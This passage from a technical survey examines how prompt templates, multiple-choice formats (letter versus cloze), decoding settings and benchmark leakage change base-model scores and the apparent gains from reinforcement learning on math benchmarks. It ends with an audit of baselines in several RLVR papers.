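A researcher who trained with the R1 template could report that reinforcement learning had multiplied the score by five, while one who used no template would report that it had raised the score by a fifth, even though the two trained models were about equally good. Liu and colleagues conclude that a template can destroy ability that training then rebuilds, and they advise more caution about claiming large gains from reinforcement learning alone.

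If the template only made answers hard to find, recovering the loss it caused would be a pure format gain. But if it also made the model reason badly, training would have produced more correct answers, although only ones that the base model could have given from the bare question. The 6.9 points are a rough estimate of the rest of the gain, because the final score is approximate and some untested prompt might raise the base model above 33.1%.

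The choice of training questions mattered more with some prompts than with others. With the R1 template, training on narrow question sets led to a lower final score. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best result, nearly doubling the score on much harder benchmarks. Liu and colleagues think the training reinforced sound reasoning the model already had, without teaching it new mathematics. The base model's score with no template supports this interpretation, since it already accounts for about 9 points of the rise.

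Liu and colleagues report base scores for their final models both with the Qwen-Math template and with no template. Their trained 7B model averaged 51.4%, which is 24.9 points above the base model with the template and 13.2 points above the base model without it. The smaller gain is still substantial, but more than a third of it comes from AIME, where the trained model solved 13 of 30 problems in a single run and the base model solved six.

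Many comparisons use only one baseline. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave each base model the same prompt as its reinforcement-trained counterpart, "to ensure a fair comparison". The models it compared this way included Liu and colleagues' own. Using one prompt for both removes a difference in the test, but only the reinforcement-trained model was trained with that prompt. Measuring how much training added to the base model's best available performance requires testing the base model with its own best prompt.

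### Joined question-and-answer text or leaked benchmarks

Liu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining explained why its models did so well without a template. Qwen's developers had said that they included question-answer pairs from chat models in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. If they joined each question directly to its answer, without markers, a bare question would be the prompt format that best matched those pairs. The base model would then already have had something close to supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they had no access to the data.

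A related experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 6.0% on the five benchmarks after further pretraining on mathematical web text. After more training on joined questions and answers, its average fell to 0.14%, much like Qwen2.5-Math-7B's collapse with the R1 template. Reinforcement learning with the R1 template then raised the score to 20.7%, compared with 14.8% for the version without the joined text. The fall fits the hypothesis if the base models were also tested with the R1 template. Testing the new model on bare questions would have been a more direct check, but the results table contains no such score.

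In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmarks themselves during pretraining. They cut off each problem partway and let the model continue. One MATH-500 prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about perfect powers and 2^24, and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question, about divisors, with five answer options.

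Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This contrast is hard to explain unless much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

The exact completions are better evidence of memorization than the answers. Every base model learns to continue text, so Llama is a fair comparison for the completions. But Llama answered only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems correctly without a template, so we can infer almost nothing about memorization from its low score on partial problems.

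Wu and colleagues also found that, on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, the official chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 72.2% to 50.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67.6% to 40.0%. The instruction-tuned versions of both models lost less than 2 points. Wu and colleagues therefore interpret much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the model adapting to the template and returning to its no-template score.

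Leaked benchmarks can explain a high score on a bare question, but they do not fully explain why the template lowers the score. If the template lowered scores mainly by blocking memorized solutions, the drop should be much smaller on benchmarks that the model had not memorized. Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over 16 samples per problem, do not follow that pattern. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the drop relative to the no-template score.

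| Benchmark | Exact completions from 60% of the problem | Score, no template | Score, chat template | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 29 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 29 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 11.5 | 37 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 22 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 49 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 39 |

The scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are low and come from 30 and 100 problems, so their percentages are rough. Still, the template reduced the model's correct answers by a similar proportion whether or not the model could complete the problems from memory. Joined question-and-answer text explains this more easily than leakage does. Both explanations could be true, since a web page with a benchmark problem followed by its solution is joined text.

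Unfamiliarity with chat markers is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues assume that Qwen's base models had not seen dialogue templates in pretraining, but this may be wrong, at least for later models. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the base model Qwen3-8B already used the correct chat template, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it only after additional training of its output layer. The markers may still cause part of the loss in accuracy. The Qwen-Math template adds both markers and instructions, whereas *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) kept the prompt's content fixed and varied only whether a chat template surrounded it. The template lowered accuracy for all six models tested on a sample of 200 mathematics problems.

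Evidence from other models is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of the problems exactly, while the further-trained version completed 5.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found weaker signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the OLMo-2 family, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training with random rewards on meaningless tokens sometimes produced large gains in grade-school arithmetic when a mathematics template surrounded the tokens, but never without the template. The difference, four runs with large gains against none, could be due to chance.

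To test reinforcement learning without leakage, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept another 300 of each length for validation. Because the answers had long decimal expansions, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. With correct rewards, the trained model's average reward exceeded the base model's best of 16 attempts per problem. Training can therefore do more than help a model recover from a bad template, although improvement at long calculations may not carry over to competition problems.

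### The same comparison with Qwen2.5-32B

A larger general-purpose model showed a similar effect. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-32B with no template and with two Qwen chat templates. One template puts the request for a boxed answer in the user's turn, as SimpleRL-Zoo's complex prompt does. The other, the Qwen-Math template, puts it in the system message. The scores are percentages, averaged over 32 samples per problem on the three competition sets and eight on the other benchmarks. HMMT is a competition for secondary-school students.

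| Benchmark | No template | Request in the user's turn | Request in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 46.8 | 41.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 34.9 | 32.3 |

The output limit was 32,768 tokens, so the templates' low scores are unlikely to come from too short a limit. The samples were drawn at temperature 1, so the effect is not limited to greedy decoding. With the request in the user's turn, the model scored 4.7% on AIME 2024, close to the 4.5% that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same model. SimpleRL-Zoo's baseline was therefore reproducible, but it was less than a third of the model's score with a bare question.

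The base model's prompt affects how much SimpleRL-Zoo's 32B model appears to have gained from training. Hu and colleagues tested the trained model with its own training prompt, and it scored 89.2% on MATH-500. That was 42 points above the base model with the same prompt, but 19 points above the base model without a template. On AIME 2024, the gain was 23 points when the base model had the same prompt and under 11 when it had no template. At pass@8, the trained model scored 48.7% on AIME 2024 and the template-free base model scored 46.9%, and the two were nearly level on AIME 2025.

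Temperature also affects the gap. At 0.6, the base model without a template rose to 75.2% on MATH-500 and the SimpleRL-Zoo model fell to 82.4%, a gap of 7 points. Training still helped, but an evaluator could report a gain of anywhere from 7 to 42 points for the same two models on the same 500 problems.

GPQA Diamond is the exception, as the trained model gains 13.5 points at temperature 1 with or without the user's-turn template. This may be because multiple-choice questions bring their own format instructions. Hu and colleagues print an example from another general test in which the question includes a request to write the final answer as a letter. If their GPQA questions did too, the model still had instructions on how to answer when there was no template. The lack of a template effect makes the GPQA gain harder to dismiss as recovery from a bad prompt, though the gain shrinks to about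 6 points at temperature 0.6.

### Training on thirteen templates at once

If training with one template mainly teaches a model to use that template, training with many might make it less dependent on any of them. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *PrAg-PO*. For each training question, they picked one of 13 templates at random. Some let the model reason freely, while others included a step-by-step cue, a requirement to put tags around the reasoning and answer, or a request to check the solution separately. All eight outputs in a GRPO group used the same template, so the algorithm never compared outputs written under different instructions.

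Each output could earn up to 1 point for a correct boxed answer and up to 1 point for following its template's format, with partial credit for including some of the required tags. Lu and colleagues found the format rewards necessary. When they kept the 13 templates but rewarded only correct answers, the model largely ignored the instructions, reasoned in free form throughout, and collapsed after about 1,500 steps.

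This result seems to be the opposite of SimpleRL-Zoo's with Llama-3.1-8B, but SimpleRL-Zoo's format penalty gave an unboxed correct answer a lower reward than a boxed wrong one. If Lu and colleagues simply add their two rewards, a correct boxed answer without the other required tags earns at least as much as a wrong answer with perfect formatting. They also used a model from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which is much better prepared for boxed answers than Llama.

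After training, the model scored about equally well with different templates, whereas the base model's scores with the R1 template and a bare question differed by 25 points. This does not prove that the variety of templates caused the change. Training with a single template might also have made the model less sensitive, and Lu and colleagues do not show the same test for a model trained that way. Testing the model with templates it had never seen would better show whether it had learned to handle new prompts.

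The accuracy gain was small. Training with 13 templates gave an average of 45.2% on the five benchmarks. With one template, GRPO averaged 42.6% and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged 44.1%. For every method, Lu and colleagues reported the best checkpoint they tested during training. The 13-template run stayed stable for longer, so there were more checkpoints to choose from.

Lu and colleagues tested the trained models with Qwen's default template but used the no-template score from Liu and colleagues, 33.1%, as their base result. This gives a gain of 12.1 points, compared with 21 points if they had used the Qwen-Math baseline of 24.2%. The ranking of trained models may be less sensitive to the prompt than these gains are. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared several trained Qwen2.5-Math models with no template and with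 two different templates, and its own method had the highest average each time.

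## OLMES: two multiple-choice formats for weak and strong models

The base models in the previous sections had to write an answer that a program could find. With a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. This always produces an answer, so *a* and *r* both equal 1, and any failure counts as a wrong choice. But evaluators can present the options in two forms, and a base model may score near chance in one and well above it in the other.

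### Scoring a letter or an answer text

In the option-letter form, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's choice is the letter it gives the highest probability after "Answer:". In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator appends the text of each option in turn and computes its probability, so the options never appear together.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower whether or not they are right. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, compared four ways to score an answer text:

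- no normalization: ln P(answer | question)
- per token: ln P(answer | question) / number of tokens in the answer
- per character: ln P(answer | question) / number of characters in the answer
- pointwise mutual information (PMI): ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")], where the second probability comes from a prompt with no question in it

The example question is "What gas do plants take in to make sugar?", and the probabilities are invented. "Carbon dioxide" has two tokens, and each of the other options has one. The character counts include a leading space.

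| Option | Probability after the question | Probability after "Answer:" alone | No normalization | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.10 | 0.004 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.33 | 3.22 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.06 | 0.0002 | −2.81 | −1.41 | −0.19 | 5.70 |
| nitrogen | 0.02 | 0.001 | −3.91 | −3.91 | −0.43 | 3.00 |
| helium | 0.001 | 0.0005 | −6.91 | −6.91 | −0.99 | 0.69 |

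The model picks oxygen without normalization and carbon dioxide with any of the other three scores. In the option-letter form, the same model would see all four gases listed from A to D. If it can use the format, it might give B a probability of 0.7. If it can't, it might give A 0.28 and each of the other letters slightly less, and do the same on all the other questions.

The choice of normalization can change scores substantially. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested averaged 33.0% with no normalization and 54.1% with PMI. On ARC-Easy, another science benchmark, PMI gave the lowest average of the four methods. OLMES therefore fixes one normalization for each benchmark. Normalization doesn't help with an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only alongside the other options.

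### When letters start to work

OLMES is a few-shot standard in which every prompt contains five worked examples, chosen by hand so that the correct letters are reasonably balanced. A model that fails to answer with letters under OLMES therefore fails even though its prompt includes five questions answered that way.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten benchmarks in both formats. The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of them. ARC-Challenge consists of harder science questions, and in HellaSwag the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Random guessing gives about 25% on all three benchmarks.

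| Base model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, cloze | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5 | 31.1 | 24.1 | 31.4 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 | 50.6 | 47.3 | 52.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 | 27.2 | 46.4 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 | 27.2 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2 | 44.4 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
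| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 51.1 | 79.3 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 | 60.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

On ARC-Challenge, eight of the 15 models scored near chance when answering with a letter, although all eight beat chance in the cloze format. They could identify some correct answers but could not connect them to their letters. Gu and colleagues say this is because answering with a letter is an unnatural task for a model trained only to continue text.

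Size does not explain which models have the skill. Five of the eight had about 7 billion parameters, while the smaller StableLM2-1.6B scored 50.6%. OLMo-7B and its later version, OLMo-7B-0424, are the same size, but their MMLU scores differ by 2 points in the cloze form and by 26 with letters. During the later version's training, its letter score on MMLU stayed near chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose past the cloze score, which leveled off. The 400-billion-token figure comes from one training run and one benchmark, so it is not a general threshold.

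The cloze form gives misleadingly low scores for strong models. Llama3-70B scores 69.0% on ARC-Challenge with the cloze form and 93.7% with letters. As models improved, developers switched from the cloze form to letters, often without changing the name of the test. For example, Llama3-8B's "25-shot ARC-Challenge" score was 60.2% on a public leaderboard that used the cloze form and 78.6% on Meta's model card, which used letters. Llama3-8B was within a point of Llama2-13B on the leaderboard but 11 points ahead in Meta's scores.

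### Keeping the better score

OLMES requires evaluators to run both forms and report the higher score for each model on each benchmark. This applies the idea from the previous section that a base model should be tested with its own best prompt. If only the letter form were used, Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B would have almost equally low scores on MMLU, but in the cloze form their scores are 11 points apart.

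However, the higher of two noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose a model is equally good in both forms, and its measured scores X and Y each have standard error *s* and correlate at *q*. The larger one is

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of *s* × √(2(1 − *q*)). If it is normally distributed around zero, its absolute value averages √(2/π) times that. Half of this average is the expected excess:

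excess = *s* × √((1 − *q*)/π)

For 500 questions at 50% accuracy, *s* is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 points. The excess is 1.3 points if the two scores are uncorrelated and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.5. The scores are probably correlated, because both formats use the same questions. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the excess is at most about a quarter of a point.

The bonus also differs between models. If one form is 10 points better, noise will almost never put the other ahead, so very weak and very strong models gain almost nothing. The bonus goes to models near the crossover, such as Llama2-7B, whose two scores differ by less than 2 points on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Averaging over many benchmarks does not remove the bonus, because it is never negative. Choosing the form on one set of questions and scoring the model on another would remove it.

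An error of about a point is small compared with the handicap the rule removes. A more serious problem is that the reported scores may not measure the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-7B-0424 gets 66.9% with letters and Llama2-7B gets 54.2% in the cloze form, so OLMo leads by almost 13 points. In the cloze form alone, Llama2-7B leads by 3 points. The rule ranks models fairly by the best performance each has shown, but OLMo's lead is poor evidence that it knows more science.

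The rule also requires benchmarks whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small instruction-tuned models on HaluEval, where the model must choose a correct answer over a made-up one. The released version always lists the correct answer first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when it answered by letter with the options in that order, 0.5% with the order reversed, and 47.6% in the cloze form. Keeping the better score would make a model that is guessing look almost perfect. Gu and colleagues considered running every rotation of the options but decided against the extra computation because their benchmarks are generally balanced. That is reasonable for their ten benchmarks, but anyone applying the rule to another benchmark should first check how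 its correct answers are distributed.

Comparing a model before and after a change needs even more care. Abbas and colleagues measured the effect of quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits. On the same HaluEval questions, 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's score by 9.8 points in the cloze form with length normalization and lowered it by 13.6 points in the form with answer letters. Over 64 such comparisons, the changes measured in the two forms had a correlation of only 0.10, although noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. If the higher score comes from one form before the change and the other form after it, the difference is hard to interpret. Reporting both scores each time avoids this problem.

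### How the OLMo developers' practice changed

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed the rule only in part. It used both forms on most of its development benchmarks but only letters for MMLU and the held-out multiple-choice tasks, because all the relevant models scored much higher with letters on those tasks.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed format for each task instead of choosing one for each model. Its main suite presents ARC, MMLU and most other choice tasks as multiple choice. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, are labelled "RC", which appears to mean the cloze format. Fixing the format removes the boost that noise gives when each model keeps the better of two scores. It seems to lower the scores of the models in the paper's tables only a little, since even the weakest scored at least 43% in each of MMLU's four subject groups.

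For decisions based on training runs with models too small for this suite, Ettinger and colleagues use bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. This is close to the per-character cloze score with its sign reversed, but it leaves out the wrong options. It can therefore show progress while accuracy is still at chance. It can also improve without the model choosing any better, if the wrong answers become more probable too.

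They also reduced noise by using full test sets where OLMES had sampled 1,000 questions. They dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ after finding that models tended to switch between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

Other evaluators choose the format by type of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses the cloze form for base models and takes instruction-tuned models' answers from the text they generate. This suits each group, but the score gap between a base model and its tuned version then reflects both training and format.

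### Which tasks favor which form without demonstrations

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung et al., 2026) compares the two forms zero-shot on 22 base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Letters | Better form, and its lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 | Letters, by 36.3 |
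| CommonsenseQA | 39.7 | 69.4 | Letters, by 29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 | Letters, by 29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6 | 89.1 | Letters, by 26.5 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 | Letters, by 23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 65.6 | 58.1 | Cloze, by 7.5 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 60.3 | Cloze, by 17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 | Cloze, by 36.4 |

Models score higher with the letter format on knowledge questions, where comparing the options helps, and higher with the cloze format on tasks that involve continuing a text. Very small models can now use the letter format too. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 51.3% on MMLU with letters and 33.6% with the cloze format.

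The gaps depend partly on the details of the test. Lee and colleagues normalized every cloze score per token. On OpenBookQA, Gu and colleagues' models averaged 10 points lower with that normalization than with PMI. Lee and colleagues' letter prompt for HellaSwag ends in "Completion:", with nothing to indicate that a letter should follow. Without demonstrations, Mistral-Small-24B's base model scored 25.2% on it, which is chance level. With two demonstrations it scored 81.4%, level with its cloze score. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 36.1% to 89.9% with one demonstration, 10 points above its cloze score. For strong models, then, the cloze form's advantage on HellaSwag is largely limited to zero-shot evaluation.

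Demonstrations can also do harm. Llama-3.2-1B's letter score on ARC-Easy fell from 67.4% with none to 46.0% with five.

### Choosing a form for each question

Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the form for each question. When they trained it on their own judgments of which form suited a question, average accuracy fell on all eight benchmarks. When they trained it on which form had worked for the model, accuracy exceeded that of the better single form by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. On the other five benchmarks, the average change was between −1.2 and +0.7 points.

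The classifier probably received the position of the correct option, since their description of its input includes "the index of the answer". This would explain the gains more simply than their interpretation, that a fixed form hides ability. Suppose a model always picks A in the letter form. A classifier that is given the correct position can choose the letter form whenever the answer is A and the cloze form otherwise. The expected accuracy is then *l* + (1 − *l*) × *c*, where *l* is the letter accuracy and *c* the cloze accuracy. The reported scores are very close to this.

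| Base model and benchmark | Letters | Cloze | With the classifier | *l* + (1 − *l*) × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, PIQA | 49.1 | 76.7 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HellaSwag | 25.1 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | 51.6 | 81.2 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, HellaSwag | 25.2 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |

All five letter scores are at or near chance, so it is hard to see how else the letter form could add so many correct answers. The classifier did worse where letters carried real information. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B scored 53.5% on HellaSwag with letters and 81.2% in the cloze form, but only 78.9% with the classifier. A classifier that recognized the better form should have had more to gain there. The gains are weak evidence of hidden ability unless they persist when the classifier does not receive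 the index.

### Letter scores for two SimpleRL-Zoo models

Lee and colleagues' plain letter scores do not have this problem, and they help explain the low MMLU baselines in SimpleRL-Zoo. The Mistral-Small-24B base model scores 31.7% on written answers but 78.2% with letters and no demonstrations, about the same as its trained version scores on written answers. The Llama-3.1-8B base model scores 28.7% on written answers and 64.7% with letters.

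Five demonstrations add only about 2 points to either letter score, so the lack of demonstrations explains little of the gap between SimpleRL-Zoo's baselines and the developers' five-shot scores. Most of the gap must come from the prompt and from having to write a readable answer. Even after training, Llama scored 20 points lower on written answers than its base model did with letters.

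## An audit of base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers

A base model's score depends heavily on how it is tested, so readers can check a reported gain from reinforcement learning against other published scores for the same base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for seven widely shared RLVR papers in their May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They found that most of the papers reported base scores well below other published figures. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its base model had scored elsewhere.

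Chandak and colleagues ran no models themselves. They took reference scores from Qwen's official reports, which used demonstrations, and from the zero-shot re-evaluations in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu also worked on. They admit that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a base model's few-shot score is not entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few demonstrations, which require no training.

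### The papers and their suspected faults

Most of the seven papers claimed large gains from very little information about correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried random or wrong rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained on a single problem. Four others trained a model toward answers it was already confident in or that its own outputs agreed on: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The remaining paper, *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers*, used reference answers, but rewarded the probability the model assigned to them instead of running a checker.

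Chandak and colleagues describe their diagnoses as guesses. The table follows the summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*

| Paper | Suspected fault in the base model's score |
|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Far below other measurements of the same model |
| *One Training Example* | Temperature too low; base and trained models tested differently |
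| *Maximizing Confidence* | Base model did not follow the output format on GSM8K |
| *Without External Rewards* | No demonstrations; unsuitable output format |
| *Entropy Minimization* | Temperature too low |
| *Self-Train?* | Temperature or prompt style may differ between the two tests |
| *Without Verifiers* | Temperature 0, which Qwen3's documentation advises against |

The essay recommends similar remedies in general: a suitable prompt format, a better answer extractor, the recommended temperature, the same output limit for both models, and demonstrations. Most of these would raise *a*, the share of outputs that finish an answer, or *r*, the share of outputs that the extractor can read.

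Temperature is the least convincing of the suspected causes. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy, but all nine models in that experiment had already been trained to write long chains of thought. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the base model Qwen2.5-32B did better on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0.

For two of the papers, the published scores allow a direct comparison on MATH-500. The reference scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

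| Model and training signal | Reported base | Reference base | After training | Reported gain | Gain over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, incorrect answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
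| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any boxed answer | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The 7B figures come from the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*. Chandak and colleagues quote an earlier version, in which training with the reward for boxed answers raised the score by 16.4 points. That gain would put the trained model slightly above the reference if the base score were the same.

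The one-example result keeps the largest gain, but its reference score is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same base model on bare questions, which would leave a gain of about 12 points.

### Why one model scored both 49% and 64%

A reader questioned the essay's treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reader found the 49% in *Spurious Rewards* believable because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% on MATH with four demonstrations. According to the reply, the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, whereas *Spurious Rewards* used MATH-500, on which two other projects had measured about 64%. One of them, SimpleRL-Zoo, reported 63.6%.

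The reply is correct but incomplete. If MATH-500 is a representative sample of MATH, a score on it has a standard error of about 2 points, so the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain a 9-point difference. The prompts or scoring programs probably differed too.

Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence on the cause because they tested the untrained model with five prompts. The last column gives *c*, the score divided by the share of readable outputs.

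| Prompt | Score | Readable outputs | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, with the request for a box in the system message | 49.4 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| The label "Math Problem:" and no request for a box | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's complex prompt | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66.2 |
| "Lorem ipsum" filler text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

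Both disputed scores are therefore accurate, but for different prompts. The model scored 14 points higher with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt, which has the same request in the user's turn, than with Qwen's default. Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt specifies a final line with a boxed answer. With their code, the model also received Qwen's default system message, so it received two requests for a boxed answer.

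The model did best after a paragraph of meaningless placeholder text, and readability explains little of that result. If *c* had stayed at 62.6%, the increase in readable outputs would have added about 3 of the 19 points. By the same calculation, readability accounts for 9 of the 12 points gained with Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt. These figures are rough, because a prompt that makes more outputs readable also changes which problems *c* covers. But they suggest that a prompt can raise a base model's score in at least two ways, and that a better answer extractor would recover only part of what the default prompt loses.

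Given only the question, the model scored even higher than 64.3%, reaching 69.0% in tests by Liu and colleagues and 72.2% in tests by Wu and colleagues. Against these baselines, random rewards produced little or no gain.

### Whether a better test would also raise the trained model

The same reader raised the more serious objection that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gain from training unchanged. The essay's authors agreed that someone should retest both models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They mainly argued that if better settings raise accuracy without training, a similar gain after training does not show that training improved reasoning. They accepted the reader's milder summary that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions.

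The disagreement comes down to one unknown number. Let *t* be the trained model's reported score, *b* the base model's score on the reference test, and *d* the change in the trained model's score if it took the reference test too. Then

gain on the reference test = *t* + *d* − *b*

The audit in effect sets *d* to zero, which leaves a gain of 6.5 points for random rewards. If the reference test raised the trained model's score by 14.9 points, as it did the base model's, the gain would be the full 21.4 points. Published scores can show that a base model was tested badly and that a different prompt could have produced part of the reported gain. They can't show that training achieved nothing, because *d* can't be determined from them.

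Hochlehnert and colleagues' results give an estimate of *d* for another model. They retested Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with its base model. The table shows averages over AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Test | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, base model with Qwen-Math template | 26.5 | 51.4 | 24.9 |
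| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 37.5 | 50.4 | 12.9 |

The base model scored 11 points higher on the new test, while the trained model scored 1 point lower. This would be expected if the trained model had already learned to handle its own template during training. The two tests used different AMC sets, and this model was trained on correct rewards, so the result may not apply to models trained on random rewards.

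### Which gains survived retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and AMC and three runs on the other benchmarks. They tuned the decoding settings for each method and allowed 4,096 output tokens for the Qwen2.5-Math models and 32,768 for the rest. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-1.5B was trained to imitate outputs from DeepSeek-R1, so it is not a base model.

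| Starting model | Trained model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | 51.7 → 73.5 | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.3 → 76.9 | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.6 → 77.9 | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 |
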